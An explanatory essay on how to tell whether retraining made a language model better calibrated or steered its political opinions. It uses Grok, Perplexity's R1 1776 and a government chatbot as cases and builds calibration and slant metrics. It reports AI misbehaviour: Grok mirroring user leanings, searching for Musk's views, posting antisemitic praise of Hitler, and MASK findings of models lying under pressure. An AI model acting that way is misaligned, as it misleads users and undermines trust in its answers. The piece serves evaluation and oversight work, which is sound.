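# How to tell whether retraining made an AI model better calibrated or moved its opinions

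## What "more truthful" means on a contested topic

Many people now take political questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Developers retrain these models often, and sometimes announce that a retrained model has become "more truthful" on subjects where political camps disagree. Its new answers may contain fewer mistakes, but they may also lean further toward opinions the developer prefers, and someone who sees only the answers cannot easily tell which has happened.

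Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes two episodes that show why the meaning of "more truthful" matters in practice. A US executive order seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", and Grok's answers moved to the right in July 2025 after Elon Musk promised to fix one he disliked. The meaning is hard to settle partly because developers use "truthful" for several different properties, and a model can gain one while losing another.

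### How developers change a model's answers

A language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It uses those likelihoods to build an answer one fragment at a time, with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The likelihoods depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which the developer first sets by training the model on an enormous body of text. Brookings' *The politics of AI*, a commentary from 2023, reports that the training mix for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, gave about 60% of the weight to pages crawled from the web, 22% to curated internet content, 16% to books and 3% to Wikipedia. Any political leanings in that text can carry over into the model.

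Post-training comes after this first large pass and shapes how the model answers. In one common method, human raters score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they liked more likely. The raters have political views too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said their bias is the one that made him most nervous. Developers also write down the behaviour they want and train toward it, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Post-training with some other aim can therefore shift a model's politics.

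A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one moment. The most direct way to study a retraining is to ask the checkpoints from before and after it the same questions under the same conditions.

Those conditions include the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs the chatbot supplies at each use, usually out of the user's sight. A system prompt changes the answers without changing any of the model's numbers. *Political Plasticity* (2026) used one-line prompts telling a model to answer from a "left" or a "right" ideology, then measured the gap between the two versions' rates of answering "Yes". OpenAI (2025) compares such instructions to a customer-service agent's training manual, and under its rules, their full text is private by default. The company has also promised never to use them to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT,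 but users who cannot read the instructions have to trust that it keeps this promise.

An outsider can infer little from a changed answer. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. When asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, it answered that official federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it does not provide commentary on past elections. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. A new system prompt, a new checkpoint or a filter placed in front of the model could each produce this change overnight. Anyone who attributes the change to retraining first has to rule out the system prompt and the filter.

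### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and neutrality

The most careful definitions come from *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A system is *truthful* if the things it states are true. It is *honest* if it believes the things it states. They add a third term, *undeluded*, for a system whose beliefs are true. In their notation, for every statement S:

- truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
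- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

Honesty and freedom from delusion together guarantee truthfulness, but honesty alone does not. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird, and reports a bird, is honest and wrong. (In practice Evans and colleagues let "truthful" cover a system that only rarely states falsehoods, since nobody can build one that never does.)

They recommend truthfulness as the public standard for two reasons. First, people can check a statement against the world without a theory of what a machine believes. Second, a rule that required only honesty would leave a loophole they call strategic delusion, in which a developer who benefits from a falsehood can train the model to believe it, and the model will then state it sincerely. Retraining can change a model's beliefs and statements together, in which case the model will still pass a test of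 honesty.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, with no pressure to lie. The test then adds pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood, and checks whether the answer changes. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). The test deliberately leaves out widely debated claims, which limits what it can show about political opinions.

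A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) uses *neutrality* to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

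A chatbot can be truthful and honest without being well calibrated or neutral. Suppose one is asked a hundred factual questions about the records of two parties, half with answers that embarrass Party A and half with answers that embarrass Party B. It correctly answers the fifty that embarrass Party A, each time saying what it believes, and declines the rest. It is truthful because everything it states is true, and honest because its answers match its beliefs. If it also attaches a confidence of 60% to each answer, it is badly calibrated, because about 40% of such claims should be wrong and none are. It is also not neutral, because it declines only the questions whose answers embarrass Party B. Fisher and colleagues warn about this pattern of one-sided refusal, and Evans and colleagues admit that a system that states nothing trivially satisfies their definitions.

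Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible both in theory and in practice. They argue that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because a moderate view is also a political position, and that staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nor can anyone confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to discern. In practice, the training text and the raters introduce biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still favour a side in a particular answer. Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways of approximating it, from refusing to answer to setting out all reasonable viewpoints.

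If Fisher and colleagues are right, no one can certify a model as neutral. Their argument still allows a comparison of two checkpoints, provided the person making it states the standard used. But equal treatment of all views is not enough as a standard. Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a model that gives every view the same standing may have to pass on misinformation. A model that becomes more accurate can therefore disappoint one side more than the other.

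Developers' documents do not separate these terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what the model believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* uses the heading "Seek the truth together" for not steering users with an agenda, which is a form of neutrality. A claim that a new model is "more truthful" could thus mean that it is right more often, that it is more sincere, or that it steers users less, and only the first of these is about error.

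### Four kinds of contested question

Whether a changed answer can count as a corrected error depends on the question.

Some contested questions concern settled facts that have become associated with a political side, such as fraud in the 2020 election or whether US inflation under President Biden was the worst ever. The America.gov chatbot cited the official price index and answered that the inflation was not the worst ever. Evans and colleagues give evolution against intelligent design as a case where the evidence is clear and the political pressure is strong. By "settled" they mean roughly that the vast majority of people who investigate a question thoroughly end up agreeing. That test is workable, but it gives power to whoever counts the investigators, and Evans and colleagues say they worry about political interests capturing the institutions that judge truth.

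*Open empirical questions* have a true answer, but nobody has yet established it to general satisfaction. The standard example is the effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment, on which informed people hold contradictory views without making any obvious error. A model can still go wrong by being too sure. Evans and colleagues would fault a model for stating flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would accept a statement that there is little sign of a large effect and that many people disagree. Calibration is the right standard for such questions, but it is harder to check because a model's answers can't be scored until the true answers are known.

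Other contested questions are *value questions*. In 2023 Brookings told ChatGPT to consider only facts and to reply "Support" or "Not support" to a series of assertions. It replied "Support" to "Access to abortion should be a woman's right" and "Not support" to the opposite assertion. ChatGPT could not have reached these answers from facts alone, because no set of facts settles what should be a right. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that there is no straightforward way to fact-check normative claims.

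Calibration has no meaning for a pure value question. Measuring it requires checking how often claims made with 70% confidence came true, and "abortion should be a right" has no outcome to check. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are true or false like any others. Even if they are right, nobody has a way to score such claims that the rival camps would accept. A developer therefore can't show that a new verdict is less mistaken than the old one, only that the model's viewpoint has changed.

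However, fewer claims are purely factual or purely value judgements than it seems. Brookings also tried "Raising taxes on people with high incomes would be beneficial to society", which combines factual questions (how much revenue the tax would raise and how much it would reduce growth) with a judgement about what benefits society. A model with better estimates of the revenue might reasonably reach a different verdict. A developer who defends a changed verdict this way should be able to show which estimates changed, because if none did, retraining moved the model's viewpoint.

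The remaining kind is *framing and emphasis*, meaning which true things an answer includes and how prominently. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, studied it with eight models and 28 debating topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They used a professional debater's list of 243 arguments for and against, and collected 6,645 answers at lengths from 50 words upward. They measured how many of the arguments on each side an answer asserted, which arguments remained when the answer had to be short, and how many words the answer spent on each. The models were selective even with a limit of 1,000 words, where none asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments. On all three measures, every model favoured the libertarian side of social topics and the left side of economic ones.

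The yardstick treats all the listed arguments as equally good, so a model that gives a weak argument less space will register a tilt. A tilt therefore does not by itself prove bias. But the method would still detect retraining that shifted the emphasis, which a count of false statements would miss. Truthfulness in the narrow sense of Evans and colleagues ignores misleading selections of true statements, while Anthropic's constitution lists selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression. Calibration can't measure emphasis, because an ordering of arguments is not a claim that can be assigned a probability.

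Calibration is therefore defined only for settled facts and open empirical questions. Better calibration "on political topics" is not a measure of the model's value judgments or what it emphasizes, and the same retraining may have changed these too.

### Two explanations for the same change

When a model's answers on contested topics change between two checkpoints, the retraining may have reduced error, meaning the new answers are true more often or are stated with more appropriate confidence. It may instead have favoured one side, meaning the new answers lean toward that side further than the evidence warrants.

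Retraining can make a model more truthful and more politically lopsided at the same time. For example, a checkpoint might have 40 false political beliefs, 20 that favor the left and 20 that favor the right. The developer looks mostly for errors that favor the left and corrects 18 of them, all soundly. The model is now more truthful, with 22 false beliefs instead of 40, but 20 of those favor the right and only two favor the left.

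A test result supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, for simplicity, that retraining either reduced a model's errors without moving its opinions toward one side, or moved its opinions toward one side without reducing its errors. An observer who thinks these equally likely learns that the retrained model scores higher on a test of factual knowledge. If a higher score had an 80% chance under the first hypothesis and a 60% chance under the second, the observer should raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 57% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6)). The chance under the second could be that high because a developer who wanted to favour a side might also train for well-known tests. If it were 10% instead, the same score would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 89%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how easily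 the developer could have raised the score without making the model more accurate.

Retraining can both reduce a model's errors and move its opinions toward one side, so a single test is rarely enough. Evaluators need one result that would be surprising unless errors had fallen, and another that would be surprising unless the model's opinions had moved toward one side.

The America.gov chatbot refused to discuss the 2020 election. Someone may have wanted to shield the president from contradiction, or to keep the chatbot out of past elections altogether. The refusal is about equally likely under both motives, so it does almost nothing to distinguish them. On the same day, the chatbot still contradicted the president about inflation, which fits a narrow rule about elections rather better than a general shield. A sharper test would have been to ask it about a false claim, popular with the president's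 opponents, concerning some other past election. We would expect the chatbot to refuse again if it was following the narrow rule, but to correct the claim if it was meant to shield the president.

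## Viewpoint steering, and how it differs from correcting an error

*Viewpoint steering* means changing a model, through retraining or a new system prompt, so that its answers favour a chosen side more than the evidence supports. Shielding a president from contradiction would be one example.

A shift in a model's answer is steering only to the extent that it goes "beyond what the evidence supports". Take a disputed factual claim that conservatives would welcome, and suppose the evidence makes it about 60% likely but the old checkpoint gave it 40%. If the new checkpoint gives it 60%, the developer has corrected an error, even though the answer has moved to the right. If the new checkpoint gives it 80%, the first 20 points of the shift were a correction and the next 20 were steering, which leaves the answer as far from the evidence as before, but on the conservative side. Dividing a shift this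 way requires an estimate of how likely the evidence makes the claim, and that estimate has to come from someone other than the developer.

Evidence cannot settle a pure value question, so a change that makes a model endorse one side's answer is steering. A change that only makes it stop endorsing an answer does not steer it to the other side. For example, if a developer retrains a model that endorsed abortion rights to set out both positions, the new answers do not favour the political right, whereas retraining it to endorse a ban would be steering.

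### Whether intent matters

A side can count as "chosen" even if nobody meant to favour it. One developer could train a model out of loyalty to a party, and another could produce an identical model because they sincerely believe the party's critics are mistaken. Users would get the same answers from both. Outsiders can test those answers, whereas intentions are hard to discern, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

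Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that a model's answers can change in ways its developer didn't intend. In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's own statements before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model had inferred it should align with the company or with Musk. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from the model's "independent analysis", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended the searches, yet they would have pulled the answers toward Musk's politics. In the same month, xAI tried to push Grok to the right, and some of its answers moved left.

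Steering is better defined by its effect than by the developer's intent. Evaluators need only name the side before they score the answers, so that they can't pick whichever side the results favour. Intent still matters for blame, and it is also evidence of steering. When a developer publicly complains about the politics of a model's answers and then changes the model, an observer should think steering more likely before running any test.

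### Four changes that resemble steering

*Correcting a factual error* moves an answer toward the evidence, regardless of which side it favors. A developer who does this can name the claim, the old answer and the evidence against it. Even sound corrections can leave a model lopsided if the developer looks for errors on only one side.

*Removing refusals* makes a model answer questions it used to decline. To do this, the developer has to train the model on example answers, which affect what it says as well as how much it says. A developer can also remove only the refusals that protected one side.

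*Training for balance* is meant to make a model treat opposing views similarly. Anthropic trains its Claude models for even-handedness and checks whether they respond differently to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Balance conflicts with accuracy when the evidence strongly favours one side. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a version of Grok that raised fringe arguments about climate change which earlier versions had not. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler said many of them were old talking points not worth revisiting. When a reporter asked Grok about the change, it answered that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify minority views. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, since it may be repeating what people have written about it. If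 Grok's account is accurate, xAI aimed for balance but made the model favour one side more than the evidence supports.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, makes a model's answers lean the way the user leans. If mostly conservatives post screenshots of a sycophantic chatbot, it will look conservative. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The company makes two copies of a real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings, and changes them so that the user believes in aliens in one but not in the other. Grok 4's responses differed substantially in 36% of such pairs, and those of its successor, Grok 4.20, in 35%. Anyone comparing checkpoints of a model this responsive to its users has to keep the user's stated views the same.

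### Grok in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, before the retraining, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. According to Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025), he wrote shortly afterwards that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain on the result. He also asked users of X, which he owns, for "divisive facts" to train on, meaning things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found numerous falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

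On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". xAI then changed the system prompt on 6 or 7 July (reports disagree on the date). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were substantiated. The second instruction is compatible with accuracy because it requires claims to be substantiated. The first is harder to defend because it fixes in advance how much a whole class of sources should count.

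On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late on 11 July in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. It had experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had shown in a thread, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Agreement with users explains part of the episode, but the line about offending the politically correct pushes in one political direction whoever is asking.

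xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, and Musk said it would be "maximally truth-seeking". The company published no safety report at the time, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August, the company did report a test of political bias using paired prompts, and it credited the system prompt, not the retraining, with reducing the bias.

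The company made bolder claims in 2026. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence, engineered to pursue maximum truth". Musk and others promoted it with screenshots of short answers. Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes. Grok answered "yes" when asked whether President Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, while ChatGPT answered "no". The answers to these questions depend heavily on values or on the meaning of a loaded word, so a blunt answer in either direction is not evidence of accuracy.

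xAI's technical documents contain better evidence, though little of it concerns politics. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the card for Grok 4.20 allow a comparison with Grok 4:

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a political-bias test | Yes | No | No |
| Dishonesty rate under pressure (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy rate (user suggests a wrong answer) | 0.07 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.03–0.04 |
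| Calibration error on expert questions | 0.58 | not reported | 0.19–0.26 |

*Lower is better in the three numerical rows. Ranges cover different modes of the same model.*

xAI calculated the last row by asking each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence, compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and combined the gaps into one figure (a weighted root mean square). A fall from 0.58 to 0.19 is a large gain in calibration. But Humanity's Last Exam doesn't test contested political claims, and a model can become much better calibrated on hard academic questions while its political answers shift in any direction.

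xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes factual correctness as core to the company's "mission of truth-seeking". In the card, Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 on the company's own measures. It made unsupported claims in 1.7% of cases, compared with 0.98% for Grok 4.5, and answered 81.6% of difficult search questions correctly, compared with 85.3%. The card includes tests of honesty and sycophancy but none of political bias.

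### The New York Times analysis

The New York Times published the most detailed outside measurement of Grok's politics around the start of September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets programmers send text to the model directly and supply their own system prompt. They supplied the system prompts xAI had used on different dates to approximately recreate the Grok of each date, and collected thousands of answers.

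By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers markedly to the left, but xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Three days later, with new instructions not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two.

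Some of Grok's answers changed soon after Musk complained about them. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) notes that the next day's answer was low fertility rates, a theme Musk often raises. Choosing the biggest threat is largely a question of values, and no new evidence appeared overnight, so this change fits the definition of steering better than any other in Grok's history.

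Grok's answers about political violence are harder to classify. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the July prompt, it answered that data suggest the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". That seems to reverse its June statement about right-wing violence, but the June statement was about deaths and the July one was about the number of incidents, so both could be true. Someone would have to check the July answer against counts of incidents before calling it an error or a correction.

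Replaying old prompts is a good way to isolate the effect of instructions. If only the prompt changes and the model stays the same, a consistent difference in the answers comes from the prompt. We can learn little about retraining this way, because the weights that retraining would change are held fixed. xAI sells businesses a version without the editorial instructions, and on the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the instructions, more than the underlying model, seem to have produced the public chatbot's slant. But "neutral" is relative here, because the Times itself noted studies that find a left lean in ChatGPT and Gemini, and Musk could reply that the version without instructions was the slanted one.

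The replay also requires the right prompts. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a line about offending the politically correct, but that line does not appear in the company's published prompt history, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Replaying only the published prompts therefore can't fully recreate the Grok of 8 July.

Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* compared the retrained model, Grok 4, with other leading models on 2,500 political statements. According to Plushcap's summary of the same title, all the models came out left of centre, including Grok 4, although its answers swung between the far left and the far right more than the others' did. It was also unexpectedly critical of Musk's companies. If the summary is accurate, the retraining that Musk promised in June did not produce a uniformly right-wing model. But Grok 4's position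 in July does not show how far retraining had moved it. Measuring that would require asking Grok 3 and Grok 4 the same questions under the same system prompt.

Retraining is also harder to inspect than a prompt, which critics can read if it is published. A developer can select the training text, reward the answers it prefers, or use a variant of distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs while adding an ideological slant. Researchers told Axios that such methods could be more pervasive and harder to detect than crude interventions.

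### R1 1776

A second case involves different politics and an actual retraining. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The original avoided topics that the Chinese government censors or repeated official positions on them. On its page for *R1 1776*, Perplexity says that it post-trained the model to remove this censorship and that the result provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

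Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* describes how the company built its training data. Human experts listed about 300 topics known to be censored. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier, a program that recognises such topics in several languages. The company then searched its users' questions for ones that triggered the classifier with high confidence, and kept those from users who had given permission. This yielded about 40,000 prompts, according to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*. Perplexity paired the prompts with answers that included written-out reasoning and trained the model on the pairs.

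To evaluate the new model, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test questions in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. The company also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which R1 1776 performed about as well as the original. These tests can show that the refusals are gone and that retraining did not damage the model's reasoning, but they don't check whether what the model now says about China is true.

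In one published example, Perplexity asked both models how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. The original declined to make financial predictions and restated China's claim to Taiwan. The modified model, eWeek reports, gave a detailed financial analysis and warned that China might retaliate against American firms with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. This example mixes three kinds of change. The retraining removed a refusal, and it removed a political position, China's claim to Taiwan, without necessarily adding another. It also added a forecast about retaliation, which is reasonable but can't be scored later because "might" gives no probability.

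Other answers would be easier to classify. An answer that Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 restores a documented fact, while an answer that Taiwan ought to be independent adds an opinion. Perplexity's test would treat both as successes, because neither evades the question. It might even penalise a careful answer that sets out the competing claims to Taiwan, if a judge found it sanitised. A developer could therefore score well by training a model to repeat American positions as readily as the original repeated Chinese ones. There is no evidence that Perplexity did so, but its evaluation could not have detected it. (The name, which recalls the year of the American Declaration of Independence, is hardly neutral.)

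### When the developer may be right

If a model had a slant and its developer removed it, we would expect its answers to shift visibly to one side. Musk made this case in July 2025, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces. He wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller mountain from the right, because "The right doesn't write very much!" If he is right, a model trained on the internet would absorb more mistakes from the left than from the right, and removing every mistake, whichever side it came from, would move the model's answers to the right.

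The premise that the models already had a slant has some support. eWeek reports that researchers attribute the left lean of the major chatbots partly to their training text and partly to post-training that rewards "kind and fair" responses. But a lean on questions of opinion does not show that a model gets facts wrong, and a side that writes more does not necessarily make more mistakes per page. When Musk collected corrections, he asked for facts that were "politically incorrect". That term usually means offensive to the left, so even true submissions would have corrected errors in only one direction.

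To show that retraining corrected Grok's errors rather than shifted its opinions, xAI would need to list the claims the earlier Grok got wrong, with evidence, and include corrections the right would dislike. It would also need to report accuracy on political claims before and after retraining, measured with the same system prompt. xAI's published calibration figures cover expert exam questions, and the company stopped reporting a political-bias test after Grok 4.

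Perplexity starts from a stronger position because the earlier slant had a known cause, anyone could observe it by asking DeepSeek-R1 about a censored topic, and the experts made their list without having to decide which opinions were correct. Perplexity lacks a measure of accuracy and a check on topics where an American audience would welcome a false or exaggerated answer. Outsiders can supply both, because the weights of the original and modified models are public. They could ask both models the same factual questions, half with answers that embarrass the Chinese government and half with answers that embarrass the US government, and count each model's errors on each half.

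## Measuring whether a shift in answers reduced error or favoured a side

Outsiders could count the errors that DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776 make on each half of a list of questions, provided every answer is plainly right or wrong. Probabilities are harder to judge. If the old checkpoint gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and the new one gives it 70%, neither estimate is clearly wrong. Evaluators need many claims whose truth is now known, an overall score for the probabilities, and a separate measure of which side the mistakes favour.

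### Scoring a set of probabilities

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the probability a model gives each claim (p) and the outcome (y), which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A model that is certain and always right scores 0, one that is certain and always wrong scores 1, and one that gives every claim a 50% probability scores 0.25.

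Squaring the difference rewards a forecaster for stating the probability it believes. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is 60% likely and states p. Its expected score is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which simplifies to 0.24 + (p − 0.6)². This penalty is lowest when p is 0.6. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability it believes, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls the Brier score strictly proper because any other answer gives a worse expected score. The plain distance between p and y is not proper. Under that rule, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%, so training a model on it would reward exaggeration.

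*Expected calibration error* measures only calibration. Like the figure xAI reported for Humanity's Last Exam, it groups claims into bands by stated probability and compares those probabilities with the share of claims in each band that are true. It then averages the absolute gaps, giving more weight to bands with more claims, whereas xAI's figure squares the gaps first.

A model can have a calibration error of zero without separating likely claims from unlikely ones. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, point out that a model which gives every case the overall average is calibrated by definition. If half the claims in a set are 90% likely and half are 30% likely, a model that gives each claim its correct probability has a calibration error of zero, but so does a model that gives every claim 60%. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.15 and 0.24.

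The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts that explain such differences:

Brier score = reliability − discrimination + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that were true, among claims with the same stated probability. Despite the name, a high value is bad. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) uses the plainer word "miscalibration".
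- Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share true at each stated probability and the share true overall. It is large when the model's probabilities separate true claims from false ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall share true multiplied by the overall share false. It depends only on the claims, and equals the Brier score of a model that gives every claim the overall share.

In the example, both models have a reliability of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.24. The first has a discrimination of 0.09 and the second has none, which accounts for the whole difference in their Brier scores. If two checkpoints answer the same claims, uncertainty is the same for both, so any change in the Brier score comes from reliability or discrimination. A lower calibration error alone may only show that the model has learned to give cautious, average answers. A fall in the Brier score with a rise in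 discrimination is better evidence that the model has learned something.

### Slant

None of these scores shows which side an error favours, because squaring a gap or ignoring its sign discards the direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, make the same criticism of calibration measures with regard to optimism. Even Murphy's discrimination term ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case of a classifier that assigns 0% to everything true and 100% to everything false, which gets the highest possible discrimination and the worst possible reliability.

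To recover the direction, evaluators can keep the signs. The *signed calibration error* of a group of claims is the average of p − y. It is positive if the model gives those claims more credence than they deserve. Cruz and colleagues compute it for groups of people, to see whether a model's estimates of who earns a high income run too low for one race. The same subtraction works for claims sorted by political side. If A and B are the sides, then

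slant = signed calibration error on A claims − signed calibration error on B claims

A positive slant means that the model's errors favour side A.

In this example, a test set has equal numbers of claims that side A would welcome and claims that side B would welcome, and 60% of each group is true. Before retraining, the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to every A claim and 0.45 to every B claim. The table shows this checkpoint and three possible replacements.

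| | A claims | B claims | Brier score | Calibration error | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.2625 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| Numbers swapped | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Both scores better | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.2464 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| Same number for both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two numbers makes a model that favours A favour B just as strongly, but leaves both scores unchanged. With 0.52 and 0.68, both scores improve and the slant still reverses. The developer could say that the model was more accurate and better calibrated, A's supporters could complain that it now leaned against them, and both would be right. On the A claims, moving from 0.75 to 0.60 corrected an error, and moving further to 0.52 steered the model towards B. Only the last row removes the slant. It also has no discrimination, so a model that could tell which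 A claims and which B claims were true would beat it without favouring either side.

In this example the slant shows up in the calibration error, but it doesn't always. Suppose 80% of A claims and 50% of B claims are true, and the model gives all of them 65%. Exactly 65% of the claims are true, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the model underrates A claims by 15 points and overrates B claims by 15, a slant of −0.30. Cruz and colleagues describe a stricter condition, calibration within every group, which this model would fail.

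### Why outcomes matter

Anyone with access to both checkpoints can measure how far retraining moved the answers, but they also need the outcomes to know whether the answers moved closer to the truth.

The formula for slant shows why. The outcomes of the claims are the same before and after retraining, so they cancel when we subtract the old slant from the new one:

change in slant = average change in p on A claims − average change in p on B claims

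In the third row of the table, the model's probabilities fell by 0.23 on A claims and rose by 0.23 on B claims. The slant therefore changed by −0.46, which we can calculate without knowing which claims are true. To tell whether the change was a correction or a distortion, we need to know what share of the claims on each side is true. If 52% of A claims and 68% of B claims were true, the retraining would have removed the model's entire slant of 0.46. If the shares were 75% and 45%, the model would have had no slant before retraining and a slant of −0.46 afterwards.

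The New York Times could show that Grok's answers moved to the political right on more than half of the newspaper's questions without settling which answers were correct. A developer accused of steering a model can always reply that the old version was slanted, and evaluators can check that claim only against outcomes. They have to wait for the outcomes of forecasts, while for settled facts someone has to decide the correct answers, which opens the answer key to dispute.

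### Who assigns the side tags

A *side tag* marks which political side would welcome a claim being true. Whoever assigns the tags can influence the measured slant, so the developer should not assign them. The safest taggers are people from both sides who see neither the models' answers nor the answer key, and who finish before anyone scores the results.

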